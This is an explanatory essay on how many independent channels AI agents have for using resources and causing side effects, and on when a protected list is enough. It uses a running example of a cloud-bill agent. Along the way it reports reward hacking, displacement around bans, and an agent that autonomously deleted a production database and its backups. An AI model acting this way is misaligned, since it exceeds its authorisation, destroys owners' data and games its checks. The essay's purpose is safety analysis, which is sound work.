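# How many independent resources and side effects open-ended AI agents can reach, and whether the number is low only in sandboxes

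## What does it mean to count an agent's resources and side effects?

The dimensionality of an AI agent's environment is the number of independent ways in which the agent can draw on resources or change the world. An AI agent is a system that takes actions through software tools, over many steps, to complete a task. Current agents run on large language models, as chatbots do, but a chatbot can only draft an email, while an agent with the right tool can send it. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, sorted 177,436 publicly listed agent tools by whether they let an agent read data, reason about it, or act on something outside itself. Tools for acting rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. (A download shows that someone installed a tool, which is weaker evidence than a record of agents using it.)

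People who deploy agents often try to keep them safe with a protected list, a finite set of things that the agent may not change or loses reward for changing. Such a list can work only if it covers the important ways the agent could do damage. A designer might manage to list them all if there are five, but is much less likely to if there are five thousand or if nobody knows how many there are.

### A running example

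Suppose a company rents its servers and storage from a cloud provider and asks an agent to cut the monthly bill by making the changes itself. AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud business, released a preview of a more limited agent that looks into unexpected costs, recommends savings and opens tickets for engineers to act on.

The agent's objective is whatever its makers trained it or its users told it to achieve, which here is a lower bill. The company also cares about a fast website, data it can recover after a failure, good terms with its suppliers, and cash in the bank. Each of these is an attribute, a feature of the world that people care about. An objective that includes only some attributes is a proxy objective, and nearly every instruction is one. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) describes a user's prompt as a lossy version of what the user intends, one that leaves out unstated requirements,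 constraints the user took for granted, and options the user had already rejected without writing down why.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, express this mathematically. People care about *L* attributes, but the agent's objective depends on only *J* of them. In their example, the designers of a recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only revenue and engagement in the metric. They prove that, under certain conditions, optimising any such incomplete objective eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off.

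The agent's environment is everything its actions can affect, and the rules and permissions that determine how. Suppose the same agent gets the same instruction in two environments. One is a sandbox, a computing environment meant to cut the agent off from everything outside it. It holds a copy of one configuration file, which sets the number and size of the servers, and a program that calculates what the bill would be. The other is open deployment, where the agent works in the company's live cloud account and has internet access, a company email address and a means of payment.

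| What the agent can do | How it lowers the bill | What it can damage | Open in the sandbox? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edit the configuration file | Fewer or smaller servers | Speed of the website | Yes, on a copy |
| Delete backups | Less storage to pay for | Recovery after a failure | No |
| Open free accounts with other providers | Work moves onto free allowances | Control over the company's data | No |
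| Email suppliers | Discounts | Business relations, confidential figures | No |
| Spend money | Long contracts at lower rates | Cash, freedom to switch provider | No |

All five are open in deployment, even those in the last rows, which may look fanciful. In April 2026, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare began letting agents create accounts, start paid subscriptions and register web domains on a user's behalf (Cloudflare, 2026). A person must still accept the terms of service, and Stripe, the payments company that designed the system with Cloudflare, limits an agent's spending to $100 a month per provider by default.

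Permissions belong in the definition of the environment because they can change which resources and side effects an agent can reach without any change to the agent. The documentation for AWS's agent toolkit describes an agent with broad access that deletes a live database table because the table's name matches a pattern. If the account's owner gives that agent read-only access, it can suggest the deletion but cannot carry it out.

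### Resources, side effects and channels

A resource is something the agent can use up, obtain or control to get the task done. In the example, the resources include money, the free allowances of other cloud providers, and the storage that the backups occupy. A side effect is a change to the world that the task did not call for.

Deciding which changes a task called for can take judgement, but *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) offers a definition that a program can check. A side effect is any change the agent made to stored data, or anything it sent to other people, that the user did not authorise, apart from a few bookkeeping entries. For example, an agent that has to reply to a customer's email about an outage causes a side effect if it also comments on the company's internal ticket about the outage.

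Eleven language models attempted 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks, and 15.2% of the runs contained at least one unauthorised change under this definition. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, the figure was 12.8%. Much of this came from ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. Without those tasks, 4.1% of successful runs still contained an unauthorised change. These figures measure breaches of authorisation, which can be harmless, but they show that completing a task is poor evidence that the agent made only authorised changes.

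The benchmark's designers could write down what each user had authorised because their test environment had three tools and a known set of records. But according to *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), graders often cannot anticipate an agent's unrequested side effects, such as an extra item in a shopping cart, before the agent attempts the task, so they have to review what the agent did to find them.

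A channel is one way of drawing on a resource or causing a side effect. It is independent if the agent can still vary it when the other channels are limited. For example, if the company forbids its agent to delete backups, email suppliers or spend money, and freezes the configuration file, the agent can still open free accounts, so opening accounts is an independent channel. The dimensionality of an environment is the number of independent channels it has. Even the sandbox may have more than one, because a configuration file with three settings that can be changed separately provides three independent channels.

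Two things with different names can share a channel. In April 2026, a coding agent at PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses, ran into a problem with its credentials and, while trying to fix it on its own, deleted a storage volume with a single command. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the volume held both the live database and the backups, so they were deleted together. A table like the one above would have given live data and backups a row each, but the command reached both through one channel, and one lock on the volume would have protected both.

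The same case shows that an owner can misjudge which channels are open. The agent used an access token that was meant for a limited function but carried broad permissions over the company's infrastructure. Dimensionality depends on the access the agent actually has, whatever its owner believes.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Suppose the cloud-bill agent is deployed. It finds that backups are expensive and plans to delete them. When the company forbids deleting backups, the agent shortens their retention period from ninety days to one, so they expire on their own. When the company forbids that too, the agent moves the backups to a free account with an unvetted provider. Each plan lowers the bill without breaking the rules in force at the time.

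Alignment researchers call this the nearest unblocked strategy problem. *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI alignment, describes an agent whose criterion ranks some action *X* highest. If the designers add a penalty that they hope will exclude everything bad about *X*, the agent may next choose *X′*, the action most like *X* that does not trigger the penalty. This happens because whatever made *X* score well tends to make similar actions score well too.

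The entry illustrates this with an imaginary AI whose goal is human happiness. It plans to give people heroin, so the programmers add a penalty for that. It turns to cocaine, then to a new, unlisted drug, then to a machine that administers the heroin, then to paying humans to administer it, then to an advertising campaign for voluntary use. Each patch appears to work until the AI becomes more capable and discovers options it could not see before. New tools or wider permissions could have the same effect even if the agent became no smarter.

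Displacement is the shift from a blocked channel to an open one. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) produced it in a toy experiment in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They rewarded a small language model for using any of four filler words and penalised the three that their monitor could detect, and the model settled on the fourth. They chose settings in which penalties fail this way, so the result gives little evidence of how often displacement happens elsewhere.

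The number of routes matters because an optimiser needs only one. If ten routes lead to the same saving and a list blocks nine of them, the list may prevent almost none of the harm, unless the last route is harder to use or does less damage. Arbital illustrates the problem with noughts and crosses. If a player is forbidden the centre square, anyone can check the other eight and confirm that none of them does the centre's job. In a larger domain nobody can complete that check. Arbital's *Almost all real-world domains are rich* notes that even a game of chess against a real person can be won by bribing the referee.

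The wording of the company's rules also matters. "Do not delete backups" blocks one action, while "Keep ninety days of recoverable backups in our own account" protects an attribute and rules out all three of the agent's plans. A protected list is therefore better understood as a list of attributes than as a list of banned actions. Even so, the agent can still look for savings that worsen an attribute the list omits.

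An agent might be able to infer a general rule from specific ones. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* describes a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase, is given a rule against breaking white vases, and then breaks a blue one. A better robot would treat each patch as an example and infer that it should not break vases at all. A commenter on that post pointed out that this depends on the intended rule being the simplest one that fits the examples, as it is with vases. If people reward a system by pressing a button, "get the button pressed" may be a simpler fit to everything the system has seen than the rule they intended, and the system could then learn the wrong rule.

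Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a different objection in the comments under the Arbital entry. He accepted the reasoning but doubted that it describes anything people will build. A system that maximises an explicit goal, with a few bad solutions ruled out, seemed to him doomed for many reasons, and he thought people should stop building systems that maximise explicit goals. If he is right, the problem is the objective, and counting channels addresses only one of its effects.

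The entry's own remedy instead limits the agent to strategies that people have approved, rather than allowing everything they haven't banned. For the cloud-bill agent, this could mean permission to change three settings and nothing else. This in effect shrinks the environment, so the agent can no longer make a good saving that nobody thought to approve.

### Why a count of tools is the wrong number

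Tools are easy to count, but the count can be higher or lower than the number of channels. Stein puts the number of public agent tools at about 4,900 in January 2025 and 177,000 in February 2026, a 36-fold rise in thirteen months.

A count of tools can be too high, because several tools may reach the same resource. In one of Stein's examples, ChatGPT can reach the files in a user's Google Drive with three tools, which are a dedicated Drive tool, a web browser with the user's login, and code run with an access token. Locking the files blocks all three, but banning the Drive tool leaves the other two available, which is a small example of the nearest unblocked strategy problem.

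Perhaps more often, the count is far too low, because a general-purpose tool, such as a browser or a command shell, allows an unrestricted range of actions. AWS offers agents a single tool that can run any of more than 15,000 operations on its cloud, subject to the account's permissions. An agent with that one tool could carry out most of the cloud-bill example. But 15,000 isn't the right number either, because many of those operations only read information and many others are different ways of changing the same thing.

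Engineers can also change the count just by packaging an agent's abilities differently. Most agents work through a few general tools, and *TheMCPCompany* (2025) replaced these with a large number of task-specific ones. Such a swap increases the number of tools even if the agent can reach nothing new. Stein concedes that counting tools cannot meaningfully track what agents do with general-purpose tools, which had grown to half of all downloads by early 2026.

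So the number of independent channels can't be found by listing an agent's tools. Two questions remain. The first is whether the number is in fact low in sandboxes and high in open deployment. It appears to be in the cloud-bill example only because the sandbox there holds a single file. A real sandbox may have gaps, and strict permissions can limit a real deployment to a few channels. The second question is whether, if the number does differ in this way, the success of a protected list depends on the environment rather than the agent's objective. If the answer to both is yes, a company could test an agent with a given objective and list, find nothing wrong, and see the same objective and list fail once the agent had a live account.

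## When is a finite list of protections enough?

A finite list of protections is enough if it holds fixed every attribute that the agent could make worse to advance its objective. A shorter list may be enough if the attributes it omits can't get much worse. Both conditions come from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model of incomplete objectives. Their results depend on assumptions about what the agent can reach, which don't hold in some environments.

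### The model

The model gives each of the *L* attributes a number, scaled so that higher is better. In the cloud-bill example, the attributes might be money saved, website speed, days of recoverable backups and supplier goodwill. A utility function *U* combines the *L* numbers into one score for how good the state is, and this score goes up whenever any single attribute goes up.

The agent's proxy goes up with each of the *J* attributes it includes and doesn't depend on the rest, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell call unmentioned attributes. If the company asks only for a lower bill, *J* is 1.

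All the attributes draw on the same limited resources. In the model, this is a constraint, *C* ≤ 0, where *C* increases with every attribute. Once there is no slack left, the agent can raise one attribute only by lowering another. Each attribute also has a floor, the worst value it can reach. The floor for days of backups is zero, while the floor for cash is far below zero if the agent can borrow.

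The agent starts from the present state and changes the world step by step, within these limits, until its proxy score approaches its maximum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume almost nothing about the route it takes, so their results apply to any optimiser that keeps going for long enough.

### What happens to the attributes an objective omits

Theorem 1 in their paper concerns an agent whose optimisation converges, meaning that the world settles into a final state. In that state, every unmentioned attribute is at its lowest possible value.

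Suppose, for contradiction, that the agent has settled on a state in which some backups remain. Deleting a few more would not lower its score, because the score does not include backups. The agent could use the money this frees to lower the bill, which would raise its score. So the state was not the best one available, and the agent would not have settled there. The same argument works for any unmentioned attribute that is still above its floor. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the economics of contracts, in which workers neglect the tasks their employer finds hard to measure.

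This need not be a disaster. Some attributes matter little, and some have floors that people can live with.

The proof relies on *C* increasing with every attribute, because this guarantees that any sacrifice frees something the agent can use. This is plausible for backups but less so for suppliers' goodwill, since offending a supplier saves nothing unless the agent can contact the supplier and extract a discount. In effect, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that their agent can lower any attribute and benefit from doing so. If an agent cannot reach an attribute, or gains nothing by lowering it, the proof fails for that attribute and the agent has no reason to lower it.

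### How much worse things can get

Theorem 2 is about the size of the damage, and it depends on a condition called compactness. The condition applies to the set of states that satisfy the resource constraint, whether or not they respect the floors, and whose utility is at least some chosen level, such as the level at which the company goes bankrupt. Whatever level is chosen, this set must be bounded and include its own edges. Moving far enough in any one direction therefore either uses up the resources or lowers utility below the chosen level.

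Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that compactness holds exactly when incomplete objectives are dangerous in the following sense. For any utility level and any proxy that omits at least one attribute, optimising the proxy ends with utility at or below that level if at least one omitted attribute has a low enough floor.

The main step resembles the proof about backups. Compactness guarantees that some state has the highest proxy score among those with utility at or above the chosen level. If the floor allows it, the agent can beat that score by slightly lowering an unmentioned attribute and raising a rewarded one. Utility is then below the chosen level, because no state at or above that level scores as high. The agent keeps raising its score until it is close to the maximum, so utility stays below that level.

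Compactness depends on the utility function and the constraint together. The philosopher Sven Neth gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* where it fails. Two attributes, *x* and *y*, may sum to at most 5, utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. The agent gives up *x* to get more *y*, and people gain at every step, however low the floors are, because a unit of *y* is worth twice as much as a unit of *x*. Compactness holds if the constraint and proxy stay the same but people have sharply diminishing returns, with utility equal to −*e*^(−*x*) − *e*^(−*y*). Extra *y* then soon adds almost nothing, while each further unit of *x* lost lowers utility by more than the one before, so the agent does more and more harm as the floor of *x* gets lower.

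If each additional unit of an attribute uses more of the shared resource than the last, the effect can be the same as that of diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell combine the two in a measure called sensitivity, the utility an attribute adds per unit of the shared resource it uses. Under some technical assumptions, compactness holds if each attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. So the danger depends on both what people value and what is scarce in the environment.

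Neth objects that compactness is too weak a condition to imply that an agent does harm, because the floors may prevent it. His example satisfies compactness. The constraint is 2^*x* + 2^*y* ≤ 20, both floors are zero, utility is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x*. The agent ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at 0. If both attributes started at 3, utility has fallen from 6 to about 4.25. If both started at 2, utility has risen slightly, from 4 to about 4.25, because the agent used slack in the constraint.

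He also thinks the condition is too strong because it excludes any utility function with a worst possible value. An agent can do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth's replacement, Actual Balance, is the condition that some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and that every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today's. If this holds, an agent whose optimisation converges must leave people worse off than they started. The result requires only a ranking of states from better to worse, not a numerical measure of utility.

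Designers can also use it to test each attribute they are thinking of leaving off the list, by asking whether any saving could make up for having that attribute at its worst. Surely no saving could make up for having no recoverable backups, so they belong on the list, but one probably could make up for the worst layout of the monthly cost report.

Designers can't safely apply the test to one attribute at a time, though, because omissions that are tolerable individually may not be tolerable together. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, illustrate this with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally valuable to its owner. If the owner leaves only the kitchen out of the reward, the robot never prefers a worse result. If the owner leaves out the bedroom as well, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning the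 other two rooms, which is a worse result.

### Holding the rest fixed

Proposition 2 describes a case where a protected list works. Suppose the agent cannot change any unmentioned attribute from its starting value, and its proxy is people's own utility function with those starting values filled in. Then the proxy equals the utility function in every state the agent can reach, so any gain in the proxy is an equal gain for people.

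A rule that an attribute may not get worse than it is now has much the same effect. It raises the attribute's floor to its present value, and an agent that gains nothing by improving the attribute will leave it there. The rule "Keep ninety days of recoverable backups in our own account" sets an artificial floor of this kind.

Designers often turn protections into terms in a score instead, which is weaker. In one current method of training language models, another model scores each answer against a rubric, a checklist of weighted criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that when the reward is a weighted sum, a model can fail a critical criterion and recover the lost reward by satisfying easier ones. For example, an agent that loses ten points for deleting the backups will still delete them if doing so earns it eleven points elsewhere in the score.

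Proposition 2 also assumes that the proxy makes the right trade-offs among the attributes it does mention. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, studied proxies that include every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. They looked at the frontier of possible states, where improving one attribute means worsening another. If the possible states are bounded, then for any frontier state, however bad, some proxy of this kind drives the world to a state no better than that one. In one of their examples, a restaurant agent cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but some proxies that increase with both still lead it to give up satisfaction completely and serve as many meals as it can. Cross and colleagues prove that such proxies exist but do not estimate how often training would produce one.

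Rubrics also provide some evidence about what happens to qualities that a list omits. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to answer medical and scientific questions, with rubrics as the reward. Language-model judges preferred the trained model when they graded by the rubric, but judges that graded without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers improved mostly in completeness and got worse in factual correctness, conciseness and relevance. Theorem 1 suggests a change in this direction, although the model was writing answers, not taking actions, and the evidence on causes is correlational.

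How well a list works also depends on how accurate its checks are. Even when Mahmoud and colleagues trained with an accurate grader, a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected 15% to 28% of the criteria that the grader had newly marked as satisfied.

Designers who can't write a complete list might instead keep revising a short one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that an objective containing the *J* most sensitive attributes improves outcomes near the present state, provided the agent never wastes resources and people replace the objective before the agent has moved too far from that state. If the agent may also waste resources, only switching it off at once guarantees no loss. Neth doubts that people could make these revisions, because they would have to measure every attribute and how much it matters, and if they could do that, they would have little need for a proxy objective.

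### Counting the constraints

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the agent can trade any attribute for any other. Many real agents can't, so a list of protections may be enough for them even if it doesn't name every attribute. The number of protections needed depends on how many independent ways the agent can change the attributes.

A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each situation. Each available policy produces an average outcome for each of the *L* attributes, so it corresponds to a point in *L*-dimensional space. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between two policies, its average outcome lies halfway between their two points. The points therefore form a shape without gaps or dents. The dimension of this shape, *d*, is the number of independent directions in which the agent can shift the averages. Researchers could estimate *d* by watching which attributes move together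 as the agent tries different policies.

*d* is the dimensionality of the environment as it affects people. Two channels that change every attribute in the same proportions together add only one to *d*, and a channel that changes nothing anyone cares about adds nothing. *d* cannot be greater than *L*, and it is less than *L* when the environment prevents some attributes from changing independently of the others.

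The number of independent ways behaviour can vary sets another upper limit on *d*. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. The expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, which can vary in *S*(*A* − 1) independent ways if there are *S* situations and *A* actions. With ten situations and five actions, there are 40 independent ways. If each attribute is also a weighted sum of the frequencies, *d* is then at most 40, however many attributes people care about.

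If the designers add equality constraints, such as "the average number of days of recoverable backups stays at ninety", each one reduces the shape's dimension by one, unless the earlier constraints already implied it. After *d* independent constraints, only a single point is left and the agent cannot shift any average. So *d* constraints are always enough to prevent harm, at least on average, but they also prevent the agent from doing anything useful.

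A useful list must therefore leave at least one direction open without letting the agent do harm in what remains. Suppose utility and the proxy are both weighted sums of the averages, and the agent does not start at the edge of the shape. If one dimension remains, the agent can only move along a line, and the list works as long as the proxy and utility increase in the same direction. If two dimensions remain, the agent can move in any direction in a plane, and some direction will raise the proxy and lower utility unless both order the points in the plane in the same way or one of them is constant across it.

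Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this. When an agent can choose any policy, including randomised ones, a proxy will rank some worse policy above a better one, with the same two exceptions. If the agent has only a finite set of policies, a safe proxy that differs from the true objective always exists, provided the policies don't all lead to the same behaviour. They conclude that designers have to limit either the available policies or the optimisation. Their test is very strict, as they acknowledge, because a proxy fails if it ranks even one pair of policies wrongly, and an agent might never come across that pair.

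The cloud-bill agent shows how the count works. The table lists four things it could do and their effects on five attributes. (The effects are simplified.)

| What the agent does | Money saved | Site speed | Site reliability | Backups | Supplier goodwill |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shrinks busy servers | Up | Down | Down | Same | Same |
| Shortens backup retention | Up | Same | Same | Down | Same |
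| Deletes idle servers | Up | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Presses suppliers for discounts | Up | Same | Same | Same | Down |

Suppose the agent has no email account, so it cannot press suppliers. It then has three independent directions (*d* = 3), although there are five attributes. A list that fixes site speed and backups leaves the agent only the direction the company wanted, which is deleting idle servers. The list can omit reliability, because here it changes only when speed does, and goodwill, because the agent cannot affect it.

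If the company then gives the agent an email account, *d* rises to 4. The same two protections now leave a plane, and the agent can lower the bill by sacrificing the suppliers' goodwill. The list no longer works, even though the agent's objective hasn't changed. Adding a third protection, for goodwill, would fix it.

Karwowski and colleagues' geometry also illustrates displacement. An optimiser that always takes the steepest route moves straight in the direction that raises the proxy fastest until it reaches a boundary of the shape. It then turns and follows the boundary in whichever direction still raises the proxy. Each new protection adds another boundary. If the proxy is roughly right, the first stretch usually improves the true objective too, but at each turn the true objective may start to fall.

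In experiments in small artificial environments, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares, optimising a proxy first raised and then lowered the true reward in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. The proxies varied in how far they were from the true reward. A rule that stops the optimiser early prevented the fall every time, but on average it gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward, depending on the environment. The rule also requires designers to know roughly how wrong their proxy is.

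A list might even work without naming the attributes that people care about, if those attributes are tied closely enough to ones it does name. In *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, an early proposal for penalising an AI's overall impact, Armstrong and Levinstein (2017) suggested describing the world with a huge number of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the rotation speed of Io, one of Jupiter's moons. They hoped that an AI could not gain great power without disturbing some of these variables. They thought a superintelligent AI would require millions or billions of them, and conceded that an extremely powerful AI could take control of the world and set the listed variables to any values it chose.

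The count covers only averages, which is a serious limitation. An agent that always keeps ninety days of backups satisfies the constraint in the example, but so does one that keeps 180 days half the time and none the other half. Constraints on averages also give little protection against rare disasters, because a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing everything barely changes an average, and the agent can make up the difference elsewhere.

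Averages are also a poor guide to harm when effects are non-linear. A website may lose no customers over a delay of a tenth of a second but most of them over a delay of three seconds. Neth notes that people may also care about correlations between attributes, which averages leave out. For example, a company can survive losing its live data or its backups, but not both at once.

Designers can handle any one of these problems by adding an attribute, such as the probability that fewer than thirty days of backups are recoverable. But this increases *L* and probably *d*, and someone has to think of the problem first.

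### A worked illustration

This example uses invented numbers to show how the number of omitted attributes and their floors combine. There are *L* attributes, each starting at 5, and utility is their sum. Their squares may add up to at most 25*L*, and no attribute can fall below its floor of 0. (With four attributes, this is the constraint in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's recommendation example.) The agent's proxy is the sum of two attributes. A protected list holds all but *u* of the others at 5.

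The agent drives all *u* unprotected attributes to zero, as Theorem 1 predicts. Each of them frees 25 units of the shared resource, so the two rewarded attributes now have 25(2 + *u*) units between them. An equal split gives the highest score, and each rises to √(25(2 + *u*)/2). At the start, the rewarded and unprotected attributes were worth 10 + 5*u* in total. People therefore lose

10 + 5*u* − 2√(25(2 + *u*)/2).

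| Unprotected attributes (*u*) | Final value of each rewarded attribute | Loss of utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 6.12 | 2.75 |
| 2 | 7.07 | 5.86 |
| 18 | 15.8 | 68.4 |

The total number of attributes does not appear in the formula, so a long list is not reassuring in itself. A list that protects a hundred attributes and misses two does as badly as an empty list in a world with only two attributes to protect.

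The loss grows faster than the number of unprotected attributes. The first adds 2.75 and the eighteenth adds 4.2, because the rewarded attributes become harder to raise as they get higher. Protecting nine of the eighteen cuts the loss from 68.4 to 31.5, a reduction of slightly more than half. A partial list helps more here than when the agent can get the same saving by several interchangeable routes, because here the agent drains every attribute it can reach and can drain each only once.

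Raising the floor of the eighteen unprotected attributes from 0 to 4, without changing the agent's objective or the list of protections, reduces the loss from 68.4 to 7.4. The agent can then take only 9 units of the resource from each unprotected attribute, and the rewarded attributes reach about 10.3. A sandbox can therefore help by limiting how far attributes can fall, as well as how many of them the agent can reach. For example, if the agent wrecks a copy of a configuration file, someone can restore the copy in a few seconds.

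Companies can also limit how much of a resource an agent uses up in open deployment. Stripe's default limit is $100 a month per provider, but the total an agent can spend rises each time it signs up with another provider. An agent with accounts at fifty providers could spend $5,000 a month.

One omission can do more harm than many if the unprotected attribute has a very low floor. Suppose a single unprotected attribute could fall to −100, and the agent gained a little from every step down. (This would need a different constraint, since squares don't make sense as a cost below zero.) People would lose about 100 from that one omission, more than from all eighteen shallow ones combined.

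The example is pessimistic in that every attribute starts at 5, the best state the world's resources allow, so the agent can only make it worse. If there are three attributes and each starts at 3 instead, an agent rewarded for two of them raises total utility from 9 to 12.2, even though it drives the third to zero.

It is optimistic in another respect, because the agent weighs its rewarded attributes correctly. Suppose there are four attributes and the proxy includes them all, but gives one ten times the weight of each of the others. People then lose 7.2, which is more than the 5.86 they lose when the proxy leaves out two attributes. This fits Cross and colleagues' warning that naming every attribute in the objective can protect people less well than holding a few of them fixed.

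## How can independent channels be counted?

The necessary length of a protected list depends on the number of independent directions in which the agent can shift the things people care about. That number was easy to find for the cloud-bill agent because the example had only four actions and five attributes. For a real agent, somebody has to estimate it from the agent's permissions, its test runs or a description of the system. Methods from statistics, information theory and computer security can give very different estimates for the same agent.

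### Tools and permissions

The easiest method is to count the agent's tools or permissions. *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (2026) defines an agent's attack surface as the number of medium-risk and high-risk tools it can see at a given step. Suppose the cloud-bill agent can see a tool that transfers funds, one that edits calendar events and one that reads server logs. If only the first two count as medium-risk or high-risk, the attack surface is 2.

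The figure would also be 2 for a pair of calendar tools, so the paper adds a version that weights each tool by its risk. Hiding every tool would reduce the attack surface to zero, so the paper also tracks how often the agent could see the tool it needed next.

Weighting the tools in a count helps account for severity but not for reach. Only 14.3% of the public agent tools in Stein's data are general-purpose, so a plain count mostly reflects the narrow ones. To weight a browser or a command shell correctly, the analyst would already need to know how many channels it opens, which is what the count is meant to find. The classification of tools as general or narrow is also uncertain, since human experts who checked it agreed with it only 72% of the time.

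The count can also go out of date while the agent is working, because an agent that writes code can write its own tools. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 62% of new tool packages in February 2026, up from 6% in January 2025.

### Rank

Linear rank counts independent channels without the duplicates that a count of tools includes. The analyst writes each action's effects on the attributes as a row of numbers, then removes, one at a time, any row that can be made by adding and scaling the others. The rank is the number of rows left.

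| What the agent does | Monthly saving ($) | Change in site speed | Change in days of backups |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Removes two busy servers | 200 | −2 | 0 |
| Removes four busy servers | 400 | −4 | 0 |
| Cuts backup retention | 50 | 0 | −30 |
| Removes two busy servers and cuts retention | 250 | −2 | −30 |

These four actions have a rank of 2 because removing four servers has twice the effect of removing two, and the last row is the sum of two others.

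Rank is the right measure for deciding how many constraints on averages a list needs, but it is hard to estimate from real data. Web traffic and prices fluctuate, so no two measured rows are exactly proportional. If an analyst measures the speed change in the second row as −4.1 instead of −4, the rank rises to 3, the highest value possible with three attributes. Analysts therefore have to choose how small a difference to ignore, and the estimated rank depends on that choice.

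Rank also gives every direction the same weight. A direction in which the agent can shift costs by a cent and one in which it can bankrupt the company each add one to the rank.

The number of directions can exceed the number of things the agent controls. Suppose the agent can change only the number of servers. With one, two or four servers, the company pays 1, 2 or 4 units and visitors wait 4, 2 or 1 seconds. These three outcomes don't lie on a straight line, so the rank is 2, but locking the number of servers would hold both cost and waiting time fixed. Someone who plans to lock controls may therefore need fewer locks than there are directions.

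### Effective dimension

Statisticians often want a count of dimensions that ignores negligible ones without needing a threshold. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial for neuroscientists, gives the example of a model with a rank of 10 in which two dimensions carry 95% of the variance. For many purposes, the model behaves as if it had about two dimensions.

The usual measure is the participation ratio. The analyst records how the attributes change over many runs, finds a set of directions in which the changes are uncorrelated, and computes the variance along each. If these variances are λ₁, λ₂ and so on, then

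participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

The ratio is 5 for five equal variances, and 14² / 104, or about 1.9, for variances of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) describes the ratio as a softer lower bound on the rank. If *n* directions have equal variance and the rest have none, the ratio is *n*. Shrinking one of those variances gradually lowers the ratio towards *n* − 1.

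Other equally reasonable formulas give different numbers. One uses the entropy of the variances, a measure of how evenly they are spread. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) shows that this number is never smaller than the participation ratio. For the variances above, it is 2.7. The two can differ most when there are many small variances, because entropy is more sensitive to them, as *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) points out. A channel that the agent seldom uses has a small variance, so the choice of formula matters for safety.

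The participation ratio also depends on the units. Two uncorrelated attributes with a variance of 1 each have a ratio of 2. If one of them is money and the analyst switches from dollars to cents, its variance becomes 10,000 and the ratio falls to 1.0002. Analysts can avoid this by rescaling every attribute to the same variance. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) did so when comparing people's and language models' answers to 15 survey questions, because the total variance differed between the two groups. But rescaling discards information about how much each attribute varies. If five uncorrelated attributes have variances of 10, 1, 1, 1 and 1, rescaling raises the ratio from 1.9 to 5.

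Variance reflects what the agent usually does, which is a more serious problem for protected lists. Suppose the cloud-bill agent has the five directions above and also, once in a thousand runs, emails a supplier and lowers goodwill by 5 units. This adds a direction with a variance of about 0.025 and raises the participation ratio only from 1.885 to 1.891. If the analyst has only 200 runs, there is an 82% chance that none contains such an email, in which case the rank won't include that direction either.

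An optimiser chooses a channel for how well it serves the objective, not for how often it has been used before. If emailing suppliers is the best way to lower the bill, the agent will do it in every run, and goodwill will fall by 5 units each time. That is more than the typical variation of about 3.2 units along the most variable of the other directions.

Protections make this more likely because they cause displacement. Suppose a designer takes the participation ratio of 1.9 to mean that two protections are enough, and blocks the direction with a variance of 10 and one of the others. Three directions are still open, and the agent now has more reason to use them. If the designer measured the ratio again, it would be 3, higher than before.

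Testers would get better data by rewarding the agent for pushing each attribute as far as it can and recording how far it gets. This would measure how far the agent can change each attribute, rather than how far it usually does. It would still miss any attribute the testers didn't think to include.

### Empowerment

Empowerment measures an agent's influence on the future by how much knowing its action helps to predict what happens later, and it doesn't require a list of attributes. It is measured in bits. If an agent has four actions that reliably lead to four different states, and chooses each equally often, its empowerment is two bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one state from four. If all four actions lead to the same state, or if the result is random whatever the agent does, its empowerment is zero.

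The classical definition uses the highest value that any way of choosing actions could produce, which information theorists call the channel capacity. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, instead use the choices the agent actually makes, and call the result effective empowerment. Suppose the agent is in state *s* and takes action *a*, and *s*\* is the state some random number of steps later. Effective empowerment is the average of

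log [*P*(*s*\* | *s*, *a*) / *P*(*s*\* | *s*)].

The top of the fraction is the probability of the later state given the action, and the bottom is its probability without knowing the action. If the action makes no difference, the two are equal and the logarithm is zero.

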